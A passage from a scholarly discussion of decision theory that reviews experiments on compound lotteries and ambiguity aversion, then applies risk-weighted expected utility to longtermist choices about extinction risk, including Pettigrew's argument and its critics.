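Recursive expected utility, a rival model unrelated to Buchak's theory, implies a different ranking. Like Kreps and Porteus's theory, it applies a second function to the expected utility of each possible mix. If that function is concave, as it is for someone who prefers late resolution, the person dislikes any uncertainty about the mix. With the square root as the second function, urn 1 is worth 0.5, urn 3 about 0.42 and urn 4 0.25.

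It is not obvious why people would apply a second function when they know the first-stage chances. Halevy suggests, following earlier work with Vincent Feltkamp, that they carry over a rule from situations in which one urn settles several bets. Suppose there is a bet on each of two draws from urn 1, and the first ball is put back before the second draw. The chance of winning both bets is then 25 percent, as is the chance of losing both. Each of these chances rises to 35 percent for urn 3 and 50 percent for urn 4. Someone who dislikes spread in her total winnings has good reason to prefer urn 1 there, and may follow the same rule when there is only one draw.

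In the first round, 104 people at the University of British Columbia bet on a colour from each urn, for 2 Canadian dollars per correct bet. Before any draw, each person named the lowest price at which she would sell each bet. A computer then generated a random offer for each bet. If the offer was above her price, she sold the bet for that offer, and otherwise she played it. An expected utility maximiser does best by naming the true value of the bet. Halevy repeated the experiment with 38 students, 20-dollar prizes, physical draws and more practice. The two model columns below use the illustrative functions above.

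| Urn | Segal's model | Recursive expected utility | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: five red, five black | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| 2: unknown mix | depends on beliefs | depends on beliefs | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| 3: ticket from 0 to 10 | 0.168 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| 4: all red or all black | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 7.74 |

Halevy counted people as ambiguity neutral if they set the same price for urns 1 and 2, and as reducing if they set the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4. Across both rounds, 22 of the 28 ambiguity-neutral people reduced, compared with only 1 of the other 114. This is a problem for theories in which people are averse to ambiguity but treat known chances exactly as expected utility theory requires, since only one of the 142 people behaved that way. Halevy concluded that failure to reduce appears to be the factor underlying the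 Ellsberg paradox.

The table may overstate the connection. Both tests require exactly equal prices, so someone whose prices differ by a few cents fails both, whatever she thinks of ambiguity. Also, 17 of the 22 people who passed both tests priced every bet at half the prize. They may have been calculating expected values or just choosing a round number. Halevy found that the association remained statistically significant without them.

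Halevy then sorted people by their prices for urns 1, 3 and 4, and counted 26 as reducing compound lotteries, allowing for differences of a cent or two. Of the other 116, Halevy assigned 58 to Segal's model and 58 to recursive expected utility. But 47 of the 116 had rankings that matched neither model, and Halevy placed them mainly by the difference between their prices for urns 1 and 4.

Ambiguity aversion should go with preferring urn 4 to urn 3 in the Segal group, and with the opposite preference in the other group. The correlations had the predicted signs in both rounds. However, the price a person gives urn 1 affects both which group she is put in and how averse to ambiguity she appears. Someone who happens to price urn 1 too high will look averse to ambiguity. If her price for urn 4 is also high, she is put in the Segal group as someone who prefers urn 4 to urn 3, and if it is low,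 she is put in the other group with the opposite preference. She fits the prediction in both cases, so random pricing errors could produce some of the support for the two models.

### Engineers and actuaries

An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In 1992 Bernasconi and Loomes replaced the unknown proportions in another of Ellsberg's urns with known two-stage chances, and found less of the typical behaviour than unknown proportions usually produce. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) reports a study of 115 students in France, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. The bets paid 50 euros or nothing, and the students chose between each bet and a list of sure amounts. Of the 30 who were ambiguity neutral, 13 reduced compound lotteries, a much smaller share than Halevy's 22 of 28. Of the other 85,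 4 did, all of them engineering students.

About 15 percent of the engineers gave exactly equal values to all the bets with the same overall chance, and so did about 15 percent of the others. A second experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, with 94 different students, suggests that the engineers' unequal values were mostly noise, so they are weak evidence that people who can certainly multiply probabilities still prefer not to treat the bets alike. For bets with a one-half chance of winning, engineers in the second experiment valued the compound version on average only 0.14 euros below the simple one, while non-engineers valued it 2.36 euros lower. Across the whole experiment, the gap in value between simple and compound bets grew with the chance of winning, from 0.36 euros at a chance of 1 in 12 to 2.23 euros at 11 in 12. The growth was clear only among students who saw the compound bets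 first.

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 125 students at Bocconi University with 84 risk professionals recruited at the 2018 International Congress of Actuaries. One compound bet used a deck of cards that was equally likely to be 25 percent red or 75 percent red. Students valued this bet about 14 percent below a simple even-chance bet. Actuaries valued it about 2 percent below, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups valued a bet on a deck of unknown composition about 19 percent below the simple bet. The correlation between aversion to the compound bet and aversion to the unknown deck was 0.48 for students and 0.11 for actuaries.

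The actuaries' results are hard to square with the claim that ambiguity aversion comes from failing to reduce. The clearest comparison is the number of people who reduced despite not being ambiguity neutral:

| Study and group | Not ambiguity neutral | Of these, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy, both rounds | 114 | 1 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, non-engineers | 25 | 0 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, engineers | 60 | 4 |
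| Aydogan and colleagues, students | 96 | 19 |
| Aydogan and colleagues, actuaries | 35 | 15 |

The studies define the categories differently, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between them. The actuaries were also older and richer than the students and played for ten times the stakes, although only one in ten of them was paid. These differences might affect their general caution, but they do not easily explain why the actuaries showed almost no caution about known two-stage chances yet were as cautious as the students about unknown chances.

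Aydogan and colleagues also used a deck that was equally likely to be all red or all black. Like Halevy's urn 4, it has all its risk in the first stage. Students valued it almost the same as the simple bet. This fits Segal's model, in which urns 1 and 4 are equally good and the mixed case is worse, and it counts against recursive expected utility as an account of the average student. But one would also expect this result if people have no particular preference about which stage the risk is in and find the mixed case harder to work out, since they can see without multiplying fractions that a deck that is all red or all black gives an even chance.

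### One paid choice or forty

The way experimenters pay people can affect whether they appear to reduce compound lotteries. In many studies, people make a long series of choices and receive the result of one, picked at random, so the whole session is a compound lottery. If people consider each choice on its own, as compound independence would justify, this method doesn't change what they choose. But someone who reduces the whole session to a single lottery, and who does not maximise expected utility, may choose differently than she would if she faced only one choice.

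Harrison and colleagues therefore gave 133 people a single choice each, and gave another 62 people 40 choices each, with one picked for payment. Their compound lotteries were gambles with a "double or nothing" stage. In the 40-choice group, ten of the choices were between a compound lottery and its reduced form. If people were indifferent and chose at random, about 31 of the 62 should have picked the compound lottery each time. The number who did ranged from 18 to 49 across the ten pairs.

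In an indirect test of the same group, one comparison found that 87 percent preferred a simple lottery to the reduced form of a compound lottery, but only 39 percent preferred it to the compound lottery itself. Many people therefore liked the gamble better in its two-stage form. Across the ten direct pairs, the group chose the compound lottery 55 percent of the time. A general dislike of compound lotteries doesn't explain these departures from reduction, but the appeal of "double or nothing" may partly explain them.

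Among people who made only one choice, Harrison and colleagues found no clear violations. This is weak evidence that these people reduced compound lotteries, because only 32 of the 133 chose directly between a compound lottery and its reduced form, and those 32 were spread across eight different pairs. In six of the pairs, there were too few people for even a unanimous choice to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Harrison and colleagues also fitted models to all 133 choices. They found no violation with a rank-dependent model but a clear one with an expected utility model, and they preferred the rank-dependent model because it fitted the choices better.

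In the published version of the study, Harrison and colleagues warn that random payment may confound experiments on ambiguity and compound lotteries. Halevy paid out on all four bets, so his results do not depend on this method, although the random offers add another stage of chance. Abdellaoui and colleagues did pay for one randomly chosen task. Random payment less easily explains differences between groups paid under the same rule, such as the engineers and the other students.

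### Preference or error?

If people dislike compound lotteries for their own sake, learning to calculate the final chances should not change their minds. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tested this with 130 students of non-mathematical subjects in Hamburg. A randomly chosen half worked through a booklet on how to reduce compound lotteries, while the rest learned three rules of Dutch grammar. In a later test on a lottery with uneven first-stage chances, 74 percent of those taught reduction found the right probability, compared with 28 percent of those taught grammar.

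Wu and colleagues measured aversion by finding, for each of two colours, the chance of winning in a simple lottery that each student considered as good as a bet on that colour. For someone with no aversion, the two chances add up to 100 percent, and any shortfall measures aversion. For two-stage lotteries with even first-stage chances, the average shortfall was 14.4 points in the grammar group and 2.3 in the group that had learned to reduce. For urns of unknown composition, the averages were 22.2 and 17.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bets on the share price of a company in Hong Kong gave a similar result, which suggests the finding is not limited to artificial urns. The correlation between aversion to these two-stage lotteries and aversion to unknown urns was 0.64 in the grammar group and about zero in the other group.

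Wu and colleagues conclude that people dislike compound lotteries because they cannot work out the chances, so a compound lottery feels like an unknown urn. They reject Segal's reverse explanation, that people dislike unknown urns because they see them as compound lotteries.

Some students may have given the calculated probability because it seemed to be the right answer, without any change in their preferences. Students had to say which probability was as good as a bet, just after one group had learned to calculate the bet's probability. The estimates for ambiguity aversion are also imprecise. Their standard errors are consistent with a true fall of about 12 points for unknown urns, as large as the fall for two-stage lotteries. The actuaries' results make that less likely, since they too were averse to unknown chances but hardly at all to compound ones.

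de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025), in *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, found similar caution in tasks that involve no compound lottery. Across three online experiments with 2,245 people, they compared simple even-chance lotteries with bets whose chances took some effort to judge. In one experiment, people saw two circles of dots and bet on which had more. Those with below-median confidence valued their preferred bet about 1 dollar below an even-chance lottery. This is inconsistent with expected utility, because a person can't think that both answers have less than a one-half chance of being right. In another experiment, people valued a compound lottery with a one-half chance of winning 2.60 dollars below the simple version.

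The undervaluation was greatest among people who were unsure of their judgements and who also showed aversion to ambiguity in a separate task. It almost disappeared when people did not find the main task complex. De Clippel and colleagues call the uncertainty that complexity creates "internal ambiguity".

On this account, failure to reduce is partly an error, because the person doesn't know the final chances, and partly a preference, because not knowing them makes her cautious. Her caution may be sensible, since a person who can't tell whether a bet gives her a 40 or a 60 percent chance of winning may reasonably offer less for it. But the caution goes away once she knows the chances. In Segal's model and in recursive expected utility, by contrast, a person can know the final chances and still care about the stages.

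Data on where people look also suggest that they try to reduce, even when their answers are wrong. Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara (2025), in *Using eye-tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries*, showed people lotteries drawn as trees and asked them to state what each was worth. Someone who folds back should look at the last stage first, whereas someone who reduces should work forward from the first stage. Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara conclude from the eye movements and the stated values that reduction was the main strategy. The evidence is indirect, since a person can look along a tree in order without multiplying any probabilities. Most participants also received a flat fee, so they had little to gain from careful answers, although a small follow-up offered incentives.

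The evidence suggests that people value known two-stage lotteries below their reduced forms mainly by mistake. The aversion is small or absent among people with mathematical training, and it mostly disappears after a short lesson. But not everyone who fails to reduce is necessarily making a mistake. "Double or nothing" gambles attracted some people, and difficulty with arithmetic does not explain why.

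The experiments also provide little evidence about the conflict between plans and later choices that is a problem for risk-weighted expected utility. Halevy's subjects set their prices, and Harrison and colleagues' subjects chose their lotteries, before the first stage was resolved. Neither group could revise these decisions after the first stage, so subjects who reduced the lottery at the start never had to decide whether to keep to their plans.

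## Risk-weighted choices about extinction and the long-term future

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make the lives in it go well. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Longtermists usually argue from expected utility that, because so many people could live in the future, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction does more good on average than anything else the same money could buy. The stakes are far larger than in the everyday bets of Thoma's long-run argument, so a cautious person may reach a different conclusion from theirs. Whether she does depends largely on whether the worst outcome she can foresee is extinction or something worse.

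### Insurance, steady improvement and long shots

In 2023 Buchak compared three kinds of programme that a donor might support. A steady improvement, such as handing out mosquito nets, does a little good almost whatever happens. Existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, slightly lowers the chance of a very bad event. An existential lottery ticket, such as a plan to settle Mars, slightly raises the chance of a very good one. Buchak gives the bad, neutral and good events utilities of -100, 0 and 100, and makes the programmes equal in expected utility. The insurance moves a probability of 0.01 from the bad event to the neutral one, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from the neutral event to the good one. The steady improvement adds just over 1 unit if the neutral event occurs.

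Buchak shows that anyone with a strictly convex risk function prefers insurance to the steady programme and the steady programme to the long shot. As an illustration, let the bad, neutral and good events have chances of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and let $r(p) = p^2$. Without a donation, the future is worth

$$-100 + 0.95^2 \times 100 + 0.05^2 \times 100 = -9.5.$$

| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain in risk-weighted expected utility |
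|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1.00 | 1.91 |
| Steady improvement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long shot | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Insurance raises the chance of avoiding the bad event from 0.95 to 0.96, and the long shot raises the chance of the good event from 0.05 to 0.06. Squaring these probabilities makes the first increase much larger than the second. A donor with a concave risk function ranks the options in the opposite order. Neither donor ranks the steady programme first, which is awkward for anyone who gives to malaria charities because they are the safe choice.

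Aversion to ambiguity can support that choice. A donor rarely knows how much a campaign changes the chance of nuclear war. Buchak represents this uncertainty by a range of probabilities and values a programme at a weighted average of its best and worst values within the range. An ambiguity-averse donor gives the best value less than half the weight. Suppose that insurance lowers the chance of the bad event by anything from 0 to 0.02, and that she gives the best value a weight of 0.25. If she otherwise maximizes expected utility, insurance is worth only 0.5, as is an equally uncertain long shot, while the steady programme is still worth 1. If she also has the risk function $r(p) = p^2$, insurance is worth between 0 and 3.84, with a weighted average of 0.96, so the steady programme is still slightly better. With a weight of 0.3 on the best value, insurance would be better. Ambiguity aversion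 can therefore offset the advantage that risk aversion gives to insurance.

Buchak leaves open whose attitudes to risk and ambiguity a donor should adopt. The donor could use her own, those of the people she wants to help, or a single attitude that morality requires of everyone. She must also decide whether to think about her own gift, with everyone else's as part of the background, or about what all donors should do together. Buchak expects many of these choices to lead to cautious giving, because many people are averse to both risk and ambiguity.

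### When caution favours extinction

In Buchak's example nothing is worse than the catastrophe that insurance prevents. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a future that is worse than extinction, in which humanity survives for a billion years in misery. Preventing extinction makes a wonderful future more likely, but it makes this one more likely too. The argument has four premises:

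1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the person choosing and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility theory.
3. In moral choices, a person should use her own probabilities and risk function, provided they are rational and reasonable, but her utilities should measure what is morally good.
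4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who chooses in this way should give to a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. She should prefer this to doing nothing or to giving to a charity that tries to prevent extinction.

Therefore, hastening extinction is the morally correct choice for such a person. The fourth premise uses a model with four possible futures, in which one unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

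| Future | Utility | Chance without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | $10^{11}$ | about 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to prevent or hasten extinction changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures change in proportion. A donation to prevent extinction raises expected utility by about a billion units. Pettigrew then applies the risk function $r(p) = p^{1.5}$, which makes an even chance of 100 or 0 worth about 35. This cuts the weight of the long happy future to about 1 in 32 million and raises that of the long miserable one to about 1 in 6.7 million, so the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much. With these weights, a donation to prevent extinction lowers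 risk-weighted expected utility by about 9 million units, and a donation to hasten extinction raises it by about as much.

Pettigrew finds that this ranking holds for any initial chance of extinction and for donations with large or small effects. The ranking is less stable if both charities also improve the odds of the better futures relative to the miserable one. With $r(p) = p^{1.5}$, a small improvement of this kind is enough to put preventing extinction ahead, but with $r(p) = p^2$ the improvement must be very large. Pettigrew does not urge anyone to act on the argument, and remains agnostic about whether to accept its conclusion or reject the longtermist's ethics.

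The starting probabilities of the two extreme futures matter most. Suppose a miserable future, extinction and a happy future are worth -100, 0 and 100, and the risk function is $r(p) = p^2$. A project lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01, raising that of the happy future by 0.008 and that of the miserable one by 0.002. Expected utility rises by 0.6 whatever the starting probabilities.

| Chances of misery, extinction and happiness | Value before | Value after | Change |
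|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | -9.50 | -9.79 | -0.29 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | -3.00 | -2.71 | +0.29 |

The same project is beneficial in the case where misery is more likely and harmful in the other. With this risk function, a small increase in the probability of the happy future is weighted in proportion to that future's current probability, while a small increase in the probability of the miserable future is weighted in proportion to the current probability of avoiding misery. The project adds four times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one, so it helps only if the happy future's current probability is more than about a quarter of the probability of avoiding misery.

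Pettigrew's model assumes a very small chance of a long happy future. If that chance were larger, and a long miserable future were still 100 times less likely than a happy one, preventing extinction could become the better choice. With $r(p) = p^{1.5}$, this happens once the chance of a long happy future exceeds about 1 in 10,000. With $r(p) = p^2$, the threshold is about 1 in 100. A longtermist who considers a long happy future a serious possibility can therefore accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

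Even with the original chances, the model compares only a few options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that a person who fears a long miserable future could work against its causes directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a good future is better than shifting it to extinction.

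Pettigrew's numbers strengthen this objection. A donation to hasten extinction raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 but lowers the chance of a long miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion. Any project that achieved the same reduction without causing extinction would be better. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could bring about a painless end, since a voluntary one would require everyone to stop having children. The more realistic means, such as war or runaway climate change, could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors with the kind of future that the cautious person wanted to avoid.

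### Choosing for people with other attitudes to risk

The argument so far applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew also offers a version that applies to everyone, in which the revised third premise is that a person whose choice could harm others should use a risk function that combines the attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. Most people seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor might have to favour extinction.

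This builds on Buchak's principle that, if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for her as if she had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Buchak suggests that a person near that limit cares five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. With $r(p) = p^2$, the ratio is three to one. Pettigrew finds the principle too strong, because it would forbid taking a gamble for someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that she would refuse it.

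Pettigrew supports the weaker principle with the example of a group of roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. They all want to reach the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three of the eight are cautious enough to prefer going down. It seems she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will share this intuition, but they explain it by a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. That explanation also fits the case of a patient who consents to a risky operation that is likely to help. The surgeon can operate without finding out the patient's attitude to risk, whereas Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid this if the patient might be cautious.

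The principle becomes harder to apply when a choice affects who will exist. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up fond of risk. The principle implies that whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the earlier child's caution favours the safe life and the later child's fondness for risk favours the gamble.

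One could instead evaluate each option using the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen. But suppose a prospective parent is choosing between a pleasant suburb, where her child would grow up cautious, and a slightly less pleasant city, where a different child would grow up fond of risk. Apart from the surroundings, both children would face the same even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. The risk-loving child would value that gamble more highly, so under this rule the parent should choose the city, even though every possible outcome is slightly worse there.

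Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew's method conflicts with respect for people's attitudes to risk even when the population is fixed. Mogensen (2022), a working paper of the same title, gives a simple example. Two people each have a welfare of 5. A fair coin toss would leave one of them with 11 and the other with 0. Both have the risk function $r(p) = p^2$, so each values the toss at $0.5^2 \times 11 = 2.75$ and would rather keep 5. But the toss is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11. Because Pettigrew applies the risk function to total welfare, his method favours a toss that both people oppose.

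Mogensen reports that Pettigrew, in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), answers that we need to justify to others only our choice of risk function, because morality already settles the utilities and the evidence settles the probabilities. Mogensen replies that someone who cares only about good outcomes has no reason to single out the risk function of the people affected, and that if she does so out of respect for them, it is odd for her to ignore what they both want. This reply seems right to me only against the stronger argument, since a donor who uses her own risk function does not claim to respect anyone else's.

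The difficulty grows when it is uncertain who will exist. Respecting a person's attitude to risk seems to require considering how good a gamble is for her. Mogensen argues that this value is undefined if she exists in only some of the outcomes, because she has no level of welfare in the others. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but that would exclude almost everyone in the distant future. We could also value each possible population separately, by adding up how good the gamble is for each member given that this population exists. We would then apply the risk function to the uncertainty about which population will exist.

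Mogensen tests this last rule with three equally likely states and the risk function $r(p) = p^2$. A dash means the person does not exist.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3, yet the rule values G at 6.67 and H at 4.56. Under G, every state has a different population, so once we know the population, nobody faces any risk. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, and the rule lowers the value of Afryea's and Beom-seok's even chances of 10 or 0 from 5 to 2.5 each. Adding a good life for Csaba thus lowers the gamble's value because the rule groups states by population.

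### What reduction contributes

Mogensen describes a rule that values gambles in two stages but rejects it, partly because risk-weighted expected utility theory applies to final outcomes. Buchak, Pettigrew, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh all apply the risk function once, to final probabilities, so their results depend on reduction as well as on caution.

A donor therefore has to consider her gift together with everything else that might happen. Buchak remarks that we can replace an uncertain status quo with a single value without error under expected utility theory, but not under other theories. Suppose we did so in the first example above and looked only at what each gift adds. Insurance would be a 0.01 chance of gaining 100, worth $0.01^2 \times 100 = 0.01$ instead of the earlier 1.91. The steady programme would be a 0.9 chance of gaining about 1.11, worth 0.90. Insurance is valuable to a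 cautious person because it helps in the cases where things would otherwise go worst. Some donors do care mainly about the difference that their own money makes, and caution gives them a reason to prefer mosquito nets.

Reduction also explains a puzzle that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will all end in dystopia, and a 0.7 chance that they will all end in utopia. For each planet, dystopia is worth -100, utopia 100 and extinction 0. With $r(p) = p^2$, the gamble on one planet is worth -2, so a cautious person prefers extinction on both. Humanity can end itself now, or wait and try to develop technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. The attempt has an even chance of success.

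Ending now leaves the gamble on the other planet, worth -2. Waiting leads to dystopia there with a chance of 0.15, extinction on both planets with a chance of 0.5, and utopia there with a chance of 0.35. This is worth

$$-100 + 0.85^2 \times 100 + 0.35^2 \times 100 = -15.5.$$

She therefore prefers to end humanity now, although waiting might let her prevent a gamble that she considers unacceptable. If she waits and the technology fails, she will be left with the same gamble, worth -2, and if it succeeds, she can secure 0. Waiting therefore puts her in a position at least as good whatever she learns. Under folding back, waiting is worth $-2 + 0.5^2 \times 2 = -1.5$, which is better than ending now. The puzzle comes from combining the theory's rank-based weights with reduction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh trace it to the weights, but folding back uses the same weights and avoids the puzzle.

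The choice of method also affects how much uncertainty about the extinction risk itself should matter. Let survival be worth 1 and extinction 0. Compare a known extinction risk of 10 percent with an even chance that the risk is 0 or 20 percent. The overall chance of survival is 0.9 in both cases, so a person who reduces values both at $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If she folds back, a risk of 0 is worth 1 and a risk of 20 percent is worth $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The even chance between them is worth

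$$0.64 + 0.5^2 \times 0.36 = 0.73.$$

The difference affects how much she would do to lower the risk. Suppose a policy would halve the risk, whatever its size. If she reduces the compound lottery, the policy adds about 0.09. If she folds back from the uncertain estimate, it adds about 0.13. Uncertain estimates thus give someone who folds back an extra reason for precaution that someone who reduces lacks.

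Buchak's treatment of ambiguity can produce the same number for a different reason. Suppose the donor knows only that the risk is between 0 and 20 percent, and gives the best value a weight of 0.25. Survival is then worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.64 = 0.73$. But if she learns that the risk is either 0 or 20 percent, with equal probability, the ambiguity is gone. On Buchak's approach, she should then reduce the compound lottery and value survival at 0.81.

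The two approaches also respond differently to evidence. If she comes to believe that the risk has a 90 percent chance of being 0 and a 10 percent chance of being 20 percent, the value of survival rises to about 0.93 if she folds back and about 0.96 if she reduces. Under the ambiguity rule, it stays at 0.73 as long as she keeps the same range and weight. Real estimates of extinction risk fall between these cases, since experts disagree about the risk and nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right. If the experiments are a guide, the extra caution about a known even chance may often be an arithmetic error, but such errors cannot explain the actuaries' caution about unknown chances.
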